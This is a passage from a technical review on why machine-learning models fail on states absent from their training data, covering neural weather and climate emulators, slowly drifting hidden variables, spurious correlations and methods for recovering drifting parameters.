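Adding a physical law might not solve this. Above the lowest layer of air, the forces on the wind around a cyclone from pressure, the Earth's rotation and the air's curved path should roughly balance. This balance did not hold within about 200 km of the centre in either the full model or the version trained without strong storms, yet the full model forecast strong storms reasonably well. Sun and colleagues consider it more promising to generate strong storms with physics-based models and add them to the training data.

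In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) produced such storms another way, by making small changes to the starting conditions of a weather model until Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They propose synthetic training data as one use of the method, although there is no observed storm to check the result against.

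FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones do better on cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models beat a leading physics-based forecasting system by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, since nobody had removed strong cyclones from those models' training data. A model that is good on average can still have difficulty with rare behaviour. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another neural network, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse when cyclones turned suddenly.

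### Weather in a warmer or colder climate

A warmer climate changes conditions everywhere, not just in a single storm. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested three neural weather models trained mainly on data from 1979 onwards: AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They ran a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023, and the simulated year was about 1.5 °C warmer.

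The forecasts were useful in all three climates. Errors were similar in 2023 and 2049, and somewhat larger in 1955. Rackow and colleagues suggest that the processes that move weather around over a few days don't change much as the climate warms. The models also start from the actual state of the atmosphere, so they don't have to predict how much warmer the world will be. However, the test may have been easier for AIFS and GraphCast because the simulated 2049 came from a model related to the physics-based one whose output had helped to train them.

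However, the forecasts tended to drift back towards the climate of the training data. Starting from 1955, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3 °C in ten days. Starting from 2049, AIFS cooled by 0.04 °C a day and Pangu-Weather by 0.07 °C a day, although Pangu-Weather already cooled by about 0.03 °C a day in the present climate. GraphCast's global average temperature stayed almost constant in 2049, but only because cooling over land cancelled warming over tropical oceans.

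A drift of 0.04 °C a day matters little in a ten-day forecast, but it would be a serious problem in a climate simulation. If it continued at the same rate, it would remove all 1.5 °C of warming in less than six weeks. Some of the drift occurred because the models receive no data on sea ice. In the simulated 2049, sea ice had disappeared from much of the Weddell Sea near Antarctica, but the models cooled the air there as if the ice were still present.

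### When carbon dioxide changes without the sea

Climate models must handle changes in carbon dioxide as well as warmer weather. In *ACE2-SOM*, Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate a physics-based atmospheric model and connected it to a simple physical model of the upper ocean. The training data came from simulations with carbon dioxide at 363 parts per million, about the level in 1997, and at two and four times that level. In all of them, the climate had fully adjusted to the carbon dioxide level, so high carbon dioxide always came with a warm sea and warm, moist air.

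ACE2-SOM was tested at three times the original carbon dioxide level, which was absent from its training data. Its errors in the average climate were 54% to 96% smaller, depending on the variable, than those of a coarser physics-based model. This state lies between others in the training data, and its carbon dioxide and temperature have the same relationship as in training.

The researchers then raised carbon dioxide by 2% a year for 70 years. Surface temperature and rainfall stayed close to the physics-based model's results, but temperature and moisture in the stratosphere jumped suddenly. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate each range of carbon dioxide with a typical stratosphere, instead of learning how the stratosphere changes from one time step to the next.

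ACE2-SOM failed most clearly when carbon dioxide was quadrupled all at once. In the physics-based model, the atmosphere warmed over several years. In ACE2-SOM, it moved rapidly towards the climate expected at four times the carbon dioxide, gaining heat and moisture without enough incoming energy to account for them. The sea warmed at a realistic rate, but only because errors in the heat flowing into and out of it largely cancelled.

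Radiation from the sea surface helps to show the cause. The heat a surface radiates depends on its temperature, not on carbon dioxide in the air above. In ACE2-SOM, the sea radiated 5 to 10 watts per square metre too much. A sea 0.87 to 1.74 °C too warm would explain the excess, but the temperature error stayed smaller than that throughout the run. The network had apparently learned to use carbon dioxide and the state of the air, as well as sea temperature, to predict this radiation, because all of them rose together in training.

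Clark and colleagues confirmed this by changing carbon dioxide while keeping the rest of the atmosphere fixed. Of the radiation flows they examined, only the heat escaping to space and the heat radiated down to the surface should respond directly. ACE2-SOM got both roughly right, but it also wrongly changed the sunlight reaching and leaving the surface and the heat radiated upwards by the surface. It correctly left reflected sunlight at the top of the atmosphere almost unchanged, but this seems to have been luck, since versions trained from other random starting weights did not.

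Training on the simulation with gradually rising carbon dioxide gave the network many more carbon dioxide levels to learn from. This made the jumps in the stratosphere less common but didn't fix the response to a sudden change or the false radiation effects. Carbon dioxide and temperature still rose together in that simulation, so the extra levels added little information about their separate effects. Examples in which carbon dioxide changes while the air and sea stay the same would be more useful. The physics-based model can calculate the correct radiation for these, as it did in the test.

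### Which missing states the models recovered

The table groups the results by the relation between the missing states and the training data.

| Missing from training | Performance on the missing states |
|---|---|
| Collision speeds surrounded by training data | Almost as good as on familiar speeds |
| Three times the original carbon dioxide, after the climate has adjusted | Good |
| Strong cyclones in one ocean basin | Partial success |
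| New combinations of familiar objects | Poor with 6 combinations in training, much better with 60 |
| A climate about 1.5 °C warmer | Good for ten days, with a slow drift back |
| Speeds or sizes outside the training range | Poor, even with 100 times more data |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Poor on intensity, good on tracks |
| New pairings of colour and shape, or of carbon dioxide and temperature | Poor |
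| A second basin of attraction | Poor unless the modeller supplied the right terms |

The models did best when the missing state lay between states in the training data, or when the same process appeared elsewhere in that data. In several of the failures, the predictions shifted towards values seen in training, so slow balls were predicted to speed up, severe storms to weaken and a warmer world to cool. Such errors are hard to notice because the predictions look normal.

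A developer who tried to catch these failures by checking whether each input was within its training range would have got the wrong warning for ACE2-SOM. The network handled three times the original carbon dioxide well, even though that value was new. After the sudden quadrupling, the carbon dioxide level and the starting state of the atmosphere were each familiar from training, and only their combination was new.

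## Why slow hidden variables leave little trace in the data

ACE2-SOM got the effects of carbon dioxide wrong even though it received the carbon dioxide level as an input. A model has less information when nobody records the quantity that matters. If that quantity also changes slowly, it can leave too little trace in the data for any model to use, however large or well designed.

### A buoy in a slow current

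Suppose a buoy logs its north–south position once a second. Waves push it about a metre each second in a random direction. A current that nobody measures also pushes it, by about a centimetre. In symbols,

x_next = x + e s + noise

where x is the position in metres, s is the current, and the noise from the waves has a standard deviation of 1. The strength of the current's effect is e = 0.01. The current has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and its correlation time τ is 100,000 steps, a little over a day.

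Knowing the current barely helps to predict the next position. A common measure of prediction error is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Its unit is the nat. Without knowing s, the best model faces a variance of 1 + e² in the next step, and with s it faces a variance of 1. The average loss therefore falls by

½ ln(1 + e²) ≈ e²/2 = 0.00005 nats per step

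A gambler would gain the same amount by learning that a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. A developer comparing the two models would need about 160,000 held-out steps for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Over longer periods the current matters far more, because its pushes add up while the waves' pushes largely cancel. After n steps, a steady current of typical strength has moved the buoy e n metres and the waves have moved it about √n metres. These distances are equal when n = 1/e² = 10,000, which is just under three hours. After 100,000 steps, even allowing for changes in the current, the current accounts for about 88% of the variance in the distance travelled. A model that ignored it would forecast a standard deviation of 316 metres, when the true figure is about 914.

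Such a model could try to infer the current from the buoy's recent movements. The average movement over n steps gives an estimate of s with an error of about 1/(e√n). For 1,000 steps, that error is 3.2, about three times the typical size of the current itself. Bayes' rule combines this estimate with what the model knew beforehand, namely that s has a variance of 1, and the variance that remains is

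1 / (1 + n e²) = 1 / 1.1 = 0.91

Seeing 1,000 steps therefore reduces the uncertainty about s by only about 9%. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it assumes the current stays constant over those steps. No architecture can do better with the same 1,000 steps, since Bayes' rule uses all the information in them. The model's predictions improve by about 0.0000045 nats per step, and confirming an improvement that small would take about 1.8 million held-out steps. The model also has to learn to make this improvement during training, despite obstacles such as vanishing gradients, which weaken the learning signal from distant steps.

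A longer memory helps only up to a point. Even a model with the exact equations and an unlimited log would leave 36% of the original variance, because old positions reflect a current that has since changed.

These figures depend heavily on e. If the current were ten times stronger, 1,000 steps would reduce the variance by 91%. A hundred buoys in the same weak current, each pushed by its own waves, would give the same reduction. So slowness alone doesn't make a hidden variable impossible to track.

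### Five currents in a million steps

Learning how the current behaves takes more than estimating its present value, because the model has to see it change many times. Suppose the buoy keeps its log for a million steps, or about 12 days. If the log contained N independent values of s, their average would have a variance of 1/N. For a slow series of length T, the variance of the average is about 2τ/T, so the log is worth

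T / (2τ) = 1,000,000 / 200,000 = 5

independent values. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

An analyst could probably tell from this log that something slow was pushing the buoy. If they divided the log into 100 blocks of 10,000 steps, the variance of the movement per block would typically be almost twice what waves alone would produce. But they would learn little about how the current changes. Even a perfect record of s would give its long-run average only to within about 0.45, nearly half the current's typical size. Five values also can't show whether the current fades gradually, swings back and forth or occasionally jumps to a new level, and these patterns can lead to quite different positions a week later.

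Logging the position ten times a second would add rows, but they would cover the same currents. Jalali and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning the Dependence Graph of Time Series with Latent Factors*, show something similar for linear systems with hidden series. Their guarantee for learning the links between the recorded series depends on the total time observed, because finer sampling adds rows but makes neighbouring rows more alike.

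### Why estimates of slow drift are often zero

Economists face the buoy's problem when they ask whether a country's long-run growth rate has changed. A common model treats each quarter's growth as a slowly drifting level plus noise:

y_t = β_t + u_t

β_t = β_(t−1) + v_t

Here y_t is the recorded growth, β_t is the hidden level, u_t is noise and v_t is the small change in the level each quarter. The usual estimation method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameter values that make the recorded data most probable. *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) shows that when these changes are small, maximum likelihood often estimates the variance of v_t as exactly zero. Economists call this the pile-up problem.

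The parameter λ measures the drift. It is the number of observations multiplied by the standard deviation of v_t and divided by that of u_t. Equivalently, it is the typical drift over the whole record divided by the standard error of the record's average. At λ = 5, for example, the level typically moves by five standard errors from start to finish.

The table gives the probability that each method returns exactly zero. The profile version of maximum likelihood estimates the unknown starting level along with everything else, while the marginal version averages over its possible values. The last column shows one of the remedies Stock and Watson propose.

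| True λ | Profile likelihood | Marginal likelihood | Median-unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 1 | 91% | 60% | 46% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

The zero estimates occur because noise has slow ups and downs of its own, which can hide a small drift when they happen to be weaker than expected in a given record. Estima's *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, a guide to replicating the paper, notes that the likelihood can even peak at a negative variance. A variance can't be negative, so the estimate stops at zero.

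The buoy's current changes by about 0.0045 per step, which changes its push by 0.000045 metres. A log of 100,000 steps therefore has a λ of about 4.5. At that value, the profile method would estimate an exactly constant current about two times in three, even though the current affects where the buoy ends up more than the waves do. Training a neural network to minimise log loss is also a form of maximum likelihood, so a network might learn a constant current for the same reason. However, the probabilities in the table apply only to the simple drift model.

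Stock and Watson's remedy starts from a test of whether the level is constant. One such test compares the averages before and after each possible break date, except dates near the ends of the record, and keeps the largest test statistic. Stock and Watson simulated the median of this statistic for each value of λ from 0 to 30. A researcher calculates the statistic for the real data and looks up the λ whose median matches it. A statistic of 5.0, for instance, lies between the medians for λ = 4 and λ = 5 and gives an estimate of about 4.2. In large samples, this estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

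The remedy doesn't add information to the record. Even at λ = 5, it returns zero 24% of the time. When the drift is large, it also needs more observations than the marginal method to reach the same accuracy, about two and a half times as many at λ = 20.

Stock and Watson applied these methods to growth in US output per person from 1947 to 1995. Average growth was 2.46% a year up to 1970 and 1.22% afterwards, but the profile method estimated no drift, with trend growth constant at 1.80%. The largest of the median-unbiased estimates implied that trend growth fell by about 0.9 percentage points between the 1950s and the 1990s. That estimate's 90% confidence interval ran from no drift to nearly five times the estimated drift, so nearly 50 years of data were not enough to tell whether the trend had changed.

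Other methods also avoid the zeros. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) claims that its approach makes the risk of pile-up negligible. But a method that never returns zero can still be wrong about how fast the level drifts. Such errors can have practical consequences, for example when central banks use estimates of the natural rate of interest, the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows. Buncic (2021), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams’ estimates of the natural rate*, argues that one influential set of estimates applied Stock and Watson's remedy to a misspecified model. The remedy determined how steeply a hidden factor trended downwards, which drove the estimates of the natural rate.

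### Correlations between unrelated series

A slow variable is also easy to confuse with other slow variables. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule showed that unrelated time series often have large correlations, which he called nonsense correlations. His example was the correlation between the death rate and the proportion of marriages conducted by the Church of England.

Yule also experimented with random walks, which are running totals of random steps. The correlation between two independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however long the walks are. For 5,000 independent pairs of numbers, the standard deviation is about 0.014. Each step in a walk shifts every later value, so a few long swings dominate the record, and two unrelated walks often swing together or in opposite directions by chance.

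More flexible measures of association have the same problem. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, studied distance correlation, which can detect curved as well as straight-line relationships. In principle, it is zero only if two variables are independent. In 2,000 simulated pairs of independent walks with 5,000 steps each, it averaged 0.5 and exceeded 0.3 in 82% of pairs. For the individual steps instead of the running totals, it averaged only 0.025.

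Zhu and Xie also prove that the permutation test, a common safeguard, fails for independent random walks. The test shuffles the order of one series many times and checks whether the original association is stronger than the shuffled ones. As the walks get longer, the probability that the test wrongly finds a relationship approaches 100%, because shuffling removes the long swings that caused the original association.

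Unlike a random walk, the buoy's current always returns towards its average, and the problem shrinks as the record grows. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) cites a proof that the correlation between two independent series of this kind eventually follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Its variance is larger for slower series. By the usual approximation, the correlation between two independent series with correlation time τ has a standard deviation of about √(τ/T), or 0.32 for a million-step log. If the log also contained 20 equally slow series unrelated to the current, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one had a correlation with the current above 0.5 or below −0.5. A model could lower its error on this log by using that series in place of the current, but its predictions would get worse once the two were no longer correlated.

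Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they compare brain activity with behaviour, because both can drift during a recording. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials, and a behaviour unrelated to them. A standard significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Several of the remedies Harris then tried, including cross-validation and removing trends, gave false positives in up to 100% of cases. Cross-validation fails here because the held-out trials come from the same session and can share the same coincidence.

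Two of the methods that worked compare the recorded session with alternatives. If the experimenter generated one of the variables at random, such as which side a stimulus appears on, they can generate many other sequences the same way and check whether neural activity predicts the real one better. If they only observed the behaviour, they can record several sessions and check whether neural activity predicts behaviour from the same session better than behaviour from the others. The second method needs at least five sessions, because five allow 120 ways to pair neural activity with behaviour and four allow only 24.

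A third method works with one session if one of the series is stationary, meaning its statistical properties don't depend on the time since the session began. The researcher shifts that series in time and checks whether its match with the other gets worse. The cautious version of this test gave false positives in less than 3% of simulations and found 89% of the real relationships with a continuously varying behaviour. Harris defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repeated sessions, not across moments within one, so a 12-day log from one buoy counts as a single observation.

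A hidden confounder can also cause a correlation that never goes away, as when two companies' share prices both follow an unrecorded oil price. Jalali and Sanghavi show that for linear systems the maximum likelihood estimate approaches the true links plus a term produced by the hidden series, so more data doesn't remove that term. They can separate the two if each recorded series has direct links to only a few others, each hidden series affects many recorded ones, and there are fewer hidden series than recorded ones. These conditions are reasonable for oil and shares, but a single buoy doesn't meet them because it records only one series.

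### Slow variables are easier to learn when someone records them

Slowness is not a handicap in every respect. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, studied linear systems whose full state is recorded at every step. In the simplest case,

x_next = a x + noise

and a close to 1 means that x changes slowly. They prove that the error in the ordinary least-squares estimate of a is roughly proportional to

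√((1 − |a|) / T)

for stable systems with long enough records, so slower systems are easier to estimate. An analysis based only on effective sample size would suggest the opposite. As *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) explains, such an analysis would make the expected squared error larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − a), which is 100,000 for the buoy's current.

The slow system is easier because its past shocks accumulate. Suppose the buoy carried a meter that recorded the current exactly. The current would have a typical size of 1, but the random change at each step would be only 0.0045, so each reading would clearly show how much of the current carried over from the previous second. A million readings would give a, whose true value is 0.99999, with an error of about 0.0000045. For a series with no memory (a = 0), the error would be 0.001.

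With the meter, the analyst could also estimate e, the strength of the current's push on the buoy. Regressing the buoy's movements on the recorded current would give e with an error of about 0.001, or 10% of its true value. The error is this small even though the log contains only about five independent currents, because the noise from the waves is independent at each step and averaging over a million steps removes most of it. This estimate assumes that the push is proportional to the current. If the relationship could have any shape, the analyst would know it only for the currents that had occurred.

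The good estimate of a is also less useful for long forecasts than for short ones. How long a current lasts depends on 1 − a, which is only 0.00001, so the standard error of 0.0000045 is 45% of it. Changing a by one standard error either way gives a correlation time of about 69,000 or 181,000 steps. An analyst with a perfect meter could therefore predict the current one second ahead almost exactly, but would be unsure whether it was likely to last one day or two.

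Simchowitz and colleagues leave to future work the case where only part of a system's state is recorded. Without the meter, the analyst has to infer the current from movements to which the waves contribute 100 times more than the current does, and most of the advantage of slowness disappears.

A slow hidden current can have a large effect on where the buoy ends up and still be almost invisible from one step to the next. A fast current with the same long-run effect would be much easier to detect. If its correlation time were 100 steps instead of 100,000, it would have to push about 32 times harder to scatter the buoy equally far over very long periods. Knowing it would then improve each prediction by about 0.05 nats, roughly a thousand times the improvement for the slow current, and a million steps would contain about 5,000 independent values. A fast current that pushed no harder than the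 slow one would be very hard to detect, but it would increase the buoy's long-run scatter by only about 1%.

### A frozen variable puts the data on a slice

A slow hidden variable causes the same problem as the thermostat when the record is much shorter than the correlation time. The full state of the buoy's surroundings includes the current, s, even if nobody records it. Over 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the current typically changes by only 0.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 around its average for that period. The log therefore comes from a thin slice of the state space on which s is almost constant, and the current is the direction normal to that slice.

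Suppose s is about 1 throughout the log. A model in which the buoy moves north by 0.01 × s metres per step fits the data, and so does a model in which it always moves north by 0.01 metres per step. If the current later reverses and s becomes −1, the first model correctly predicts that the buoy will move 100 metres south over the next 10,000 steps, while the second predicts 100 metres north.

With a log this short, a meter would make it only slightly easier to learn about the frozen current. s varies so little that the error in e would be about 0.55, or 55 times the true value of e.

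The same thing happens when a slow variable changes the effect of something else. For the patient with failing kidneys, suppose the drug's effect is

(b + c s) u

where u is the dose and s is the state of the kidneys. While s stays at some value s₀, the records determine only the sum b + c s₀, just as data recorded under a controller determined only a − b k. They can't show what a dose will do once the kidneys have declined. The hidden switch in the ring of cells was an extreme case, since it never flipped at all during the record.

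This case differs from the thermostat house in two ways. First, the owner of the house can see from the log that the indoor temperature never changes, but a hidden variable has no column in the data, so nobody can see that it barely changes. Checking whether new inputs fall within the training range wouldn't reveal it either. Second, the slice gets thicker as the recording continues, whereas a working thermostat keeps it thin for as long as it runs. The standard deviation of s within the record rises from 0.06 after 1,000 steps to about 0.18 after 10,000, and approaches its full value of 1 after many correlation times.

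Combining records from different places is quicker than waiting. A thousand buoys in separate seas, each logging for 17 minutes, would also give a million steps, but with 1,000 independent currents instead of about five. The variance of their average speeds would be about 10% higher than waves alone would produce, which is just enough to detect. But each log would be too short to show its current changing, so an analyst could estimate how strong currents tend to be but not how long they last.

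## The case that slow hidden variables can be recovered

The buoy's log contains little information about the current, and neural networks are bad at using information spread over thousands of steps. A better network can use more of the information in the log but can't add to it, so it matters how much of the difficulty comes from the network and how much from the data.

For someone who knows the equations, the best estimate of the current is a running average of the buoy's past movements, in which each movement's weight fades over about 22,000 steps. A single recurrent unit, the simplest kind of network memory, can calculate it:

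h_t = a h_(t−1) + m_t

where m_t is the latest movement, h_t is the memory, and a is the share of the old memory that carries over at each step. With a = 0.99995, this unit removes 64% of the variance in the current, which is as much as any model can remove using the log alone. So the log does support a rough estimate, and the network that makes it can be tiny. The hard part is getting training to find the right value of a.

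### Why long memories are hard to train

If training starts with a short memory, at a = 0.9, a movement from k steps ago affects the present memory by a factor of 0.9^k, and the learning signal from that movement shrinks by the same factor. At 1,000 steps the factor is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Larger recurrent networks multiply by a matrix at each step instead of a single number, but the signal can fade in the same way.

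If the learning signal shrinks exponentially with distance, the training time needed to find a distant cause grows exponentially. At a = 0.9, that time doubles with every 6.6 steps of extra delay. Theorists call this kind of exponential growth the curse of memory.

The buoy adds another obstacle, because a slightly longer memory barely improves predictions and so gives training almost no signal to lengthen it further. At a = 0.9, the unit improves predictions by about 0.0000001 nats per step, over 300 times less than at a = 0.99995.

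Starting with a close to 1 keeps the gradient from vanishing but makes the network very sensitive to small changes in a. If every movement were 1 metre, the memory would settle at 1/(1 − a) metres. Raising a by 0.00004 changes this value from 10 to 10.004 if a starts at 0.9, but from 20,000 to 100,000 if a starts at 0.99995. Raising a by 0.0001 from 0.99995 would take it past 1, and the memory would then grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ over a million steps. A step size that suits the network's other weights can therefore be far too large for a.

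State-space models, a family of sequence networks built from units like this one, reduce both problems. They typically start with units that have many different memory lengths, and they adjust the logarithm of the memory length instead of a. Each training step then lengthens or shortens a memory by a modest percentage, and a stays below 1. Many versions also scale the inputs so that long memories don't produce huge outputs. Transformers avoid the chain of multiplications because they can connect any two positions in their context directly. They are limited by the length of the context and by the computation needed to process it, which in the standard design grows with the square of that length.

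These designs help a model use distant data, but they can't make up for the small number of independent currents in the buoy's log.

Training can fail even when the data contain everything needed to recover a hidden variable. *Reconstructing shared dynamics with a deep neural network* (Benkő and Somogyvári, 2022) studies two recorded series driven by a hidden chaotic one, without any noise. Anyone who knows the equations can calculate the hidden value exactly from two successive readings of either recorded series. A network was trained to predict one series from its own previous value and a single number that the network computed from the other series. In the best run, that number tracked the hidden driver with an r² of 0.97. But 25 of the 50 runs got stuck and failed, although all 50 used the same data and differed only in their random starting weights. The runs that predicted best also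 recovered the driver best, so a researcher could pick a good run without knowing the hidden values.

### A slow parameter with a large effect

That hidden driver changed quickly, but a slow variable can be just as easy to recover if its effect is large. The logistic map is a simple equation often used to model a population:

x_next = r x (1 − x)

where x is the population as a share of its maximum and r is its growth rate. Suppose nobody records r, which drifts slowly. If there is no noise, rearranging the equation gives its value at every step:

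r = x_next / (x (1 − x))

Readings of 0.6 and then 0.864, for example, give r = 0.864 / (0.6 × 0.4) = 3.6. This works no matter how slowly r changes, because a 10% change in r changes the next reading by 10%. The buoy's current, by contrast, barely affects the next position.

Measurement errors make the calculation less reliable. With r near 3.6 and a typical error of 0.01 in each reading, the error in r is about 0.04 when x is 0.5 but about 0.34 when x is 0.9. An analyst can reduce the error by averaging the estimates of r from many steps and giving more weight to the reliable ones, provided r stays nearly constant over those steps.

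The analyst also has to know the equation. Without it, they can still look for signs that a variable is missing. If the recorded variables described the whole state, the past would add nothing to predictions based on the present, a condition called the Markov property. *Discovering the Hidden Structure of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Boyen, Friedman and Koller, 2013) proposes searching for violations of this property and adding hidden variables to explain them. In the paper's example, a traffic model leaves out velocity, so a car's next location depends on its last two locations, not just the latest one.

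In the logistic map, the violation is obvious because earlier readings reveal r. In the buoy's log, the correlation between one movement and the next is only 0.0001, and its standard error is 0.001 even with a million steps. Checking neighbouring movements would therefore miss the current, although comparing long blocks of the log might reveal it.

### Finding the slowest combination

Slow feature analysis looks for a hidden slow variable without using the system's equations. It starts from several recorded signals and subtracts each one's average. Next it combines and rescales them into new signals that each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. It then calculates how much these signals change from one moment to the next, and finds the weighted sum z with the smallest average squared change:

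⟨(z_next − z)²⟩

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. The output must have an average of zero and a variance of 1, since otherwise the slowest output would be a constant. Any further outputs must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so that they don't repeat the same information.

Suppose one sensor records s + f and another records s − f, where s changes slowly and f takes a new random value at each step. Both s and f have a variance of 1, and successive values of s have a correlation of 0.99. The average squared change between steps is then 0.02 for s and 2 for f. Each sensor's signal, rescaled to a variance of 1, has an average squared change of 1.01. Averaging the two signals recovers s exactly, and no other combination with a variance of 1 changes more slowly.

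The method can't determine whether the hidden variable is rising or falling, because z and −z are equally slow. It also can't recover the variable's original units. It finds whatever changes slowest, which could be a failing sensor instead of the variable of interest.

### Tests on systems with a drifting parameter

*Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process* (Owens and Fulcher, 2024) reviewed methods for recovering a drifting parameter without knowing the system's equations. It found six families of methods, which different fields had developed with little reference to each other. Researchers had tested many of the methods only on the logistic map or the Lorenz process, a simple three-variable model of atmospheric convection.

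Owens and Fulcher found that the Lorenz system and the logistic map were both too easy as tests. They simulated 100,000 readings of each while one parameter rose and fell by 10%, then calculated the mean or standard deviation in windows of 1,000 readings. This baseline tracked the parameter with an R² above 0.9, even when the noise was as strong as the signal. The Lorenz parameter moves the system's whole path up and down, and the logistic map's r changes how widely the readings vary. Good results on these systems are therefore weak evidence for a sophisticated method.

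The mean and standard deviation failed on two harder systems, the sine map and the Langford process. Three published methods also did badly, although a version of slow feature analysis worked on the Langford process without noise. A different simple statistic did much better on each system. For the sine map it was the centre of the frequency spectrum, and for the Langford process it was how quickly the series lost its correlation with its own past. Each tracked its parameter with an R² above 0.8 for at least two of the three noise levels. However, Owens and Fulcher chose these statistics by comparing them with the true parameter, which an analyst with real data couldn't do.

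A later method, f-SFA, is designed to automate that choice. In *Parameter inference from a non-stationary unknown process using statistical feature-based slow feature analysis*, Owens, Fulcher and Tamaki (2026) calculated 24 statistics in each window and used slow feature analysis to find the combination that varies most slowly. They tested f-SFA on six chaotic systems against four alternatives, one of which applied slow feature analysis to only the mean and variance.

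f-SFA matched or beat every alternative on all six systems. When the signal's variance was at least ten times that of the noise, it scored an R² above 0.9 on five of them. The sine map was harder, and f-SFA needed a signal variance about 100 times that of the noise to score above 0.8. None of the alternatives worked on the sine map or the Langford process. The version with only the mean and variance nearly always beat the other three alternatives, which were more complicated.

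Owens and colleagues chose four of their six test systems by searching almost 200 chaotic systems for ones where the mean and variance failed but at least one of the methods under study worked. The results therefore show that f-SFA can solve some hard cases, but not how often it would work on a new system.

Searching for slowness did make the method much better at ignoring irrelevant statistics. On the logistic map, the researchers added noisy copies of a single random series to the 24 statistics. Principal component analysis, which looks for the combination with the most variance, lost much of its accuracy by about 15 copies. Slow feature analysis kept an R² above 0.99 up to about 450 copies, then failed when there were nearly as many statistics as windows.

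The window length also has to suit the system. In tests on three systems, f-SFA needed windows at least roughly as long as one orbit, because shorter ones gave poor statistics. It failed completely as the window approached the length of the parameter's cycle, because each window then averaged over all the parameter's values. Between these limits, faster sampling helped when there was a lot of noise.

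The size of the parameter's variation also mattered. Very small changes affected the statistics too little to be detected. Large changes made recovery harder in two of the three systems because the useful statistics stopped rising or falling steadily with the parameter. For the Langford process, for instance, one useful statistic depended on the parameter's magnitude but not its sign.

f-SFA could sometimes track a parameter beyond the values in the data it was fitted to. Owens and colleagues fitted it to the first 10% of a record, which covered 29% of the parameter's range, and applied the same combination of statistics to the rest. This worked for the Langford process and for the Blasius process, a model of a food web, because the relation between the statistics and the parameter was close to a straight line over the whole range. The first 10% of the record couldn't have shown that the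 relation would stay nearly straight.

They also applied f-SFA to 44 overnight recordings of brain activity, eye movements and muscle activity from 22 people. It produced a slow signal that closely followed the depth of sleep as judged by experts, although for each recording the researchers used whichever of the first two outputs matched better. They had also left out the mean and standard deviation, because a drifting mean in a brain recording is usually an artefact, which slow feature analysis might have picked out.

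### What identifiability theorems guarantee

An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which the data determine the hidden variables, whereas simulations show that a method works on particular systems. Several such theorems come from independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover separate sources from recorded mixtures, such as individual voices from several microphones. If the mixing can be any nonlinear function and the readings have no order in time, infinitely many sets of sources fit the data equally well.

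Changes over time can remove this ambiguity. In Hälvä and Hyvärinen (2020), in *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA*, the system switches between a fixed number of hidden states. Each state sets the mean and variance of every source, and an unknown function mixes the sources into the recorded data. For sources of this kind, they prove that unlimited data identify the sources, up to a linear transformation, if several conditions hold:

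- The system can move from any state to any other, directly or through other states, and the rows of its table of transition probabilities are linearly independent.
- The analyst knows the number of states, which must be at least twice the number of sources plus one.
- The states differ in enough independent ways, and each has a different mean.
- The mixing is reversible and smooth enough, so no information about the sources is lost.

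The proof builds on an earlier result that the exact joint distribution of three consecutive readings is enough to identify hidden states of this kind. Hälvä and Hyvärinen point out that the theorem's condition on transition probabilities always holds when the system rarely leaves its present state, so slow switching doesn't invalidate the theorem.

Recovery is less certain from a finite record. In the simulations, the system had five sources and 11 states, with a 1% chance of switching states at each of 100,000 steps. It therefore switched about 1,000 times and visited each state about 90 times. The method identified the current state almost perfectly when the mixing was linear, but its accuracy fell to about 80% with two layers of mixing and 68% with four. Avoiding poor solutions also required restarting training from several random points. If the chance of switching had been 1 in 100,000,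 a record of the same length would typically have contained one switch and shown two of the 11 states. The theorem would still have held, but the other nine states would have been missing from the data.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a similar result for LeJEPA, a method for training neural networks on images and video. The network learns to turn each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. Training pushes it to give related inputs, such as nearby video frames, similar representations, and to make the representations as a whole follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The Gaussian requirement stops the network from giving every input the same representation.

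Klindt and colleagues show that if the hidden variables are independent and Gaussian, with a correlation of ρ from one frame to the next, the best possible representation is the true hidden variables, apart from a rotation or reflection. Any output can be split into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, which have correlations of ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on between frames. With ρ = 0.9, the linear part has a correlation of 0.9 and the quadratic part only 0.81. Any nonlinear part therefore makes the output less similar from frame to frame, so training for similarity removes it.

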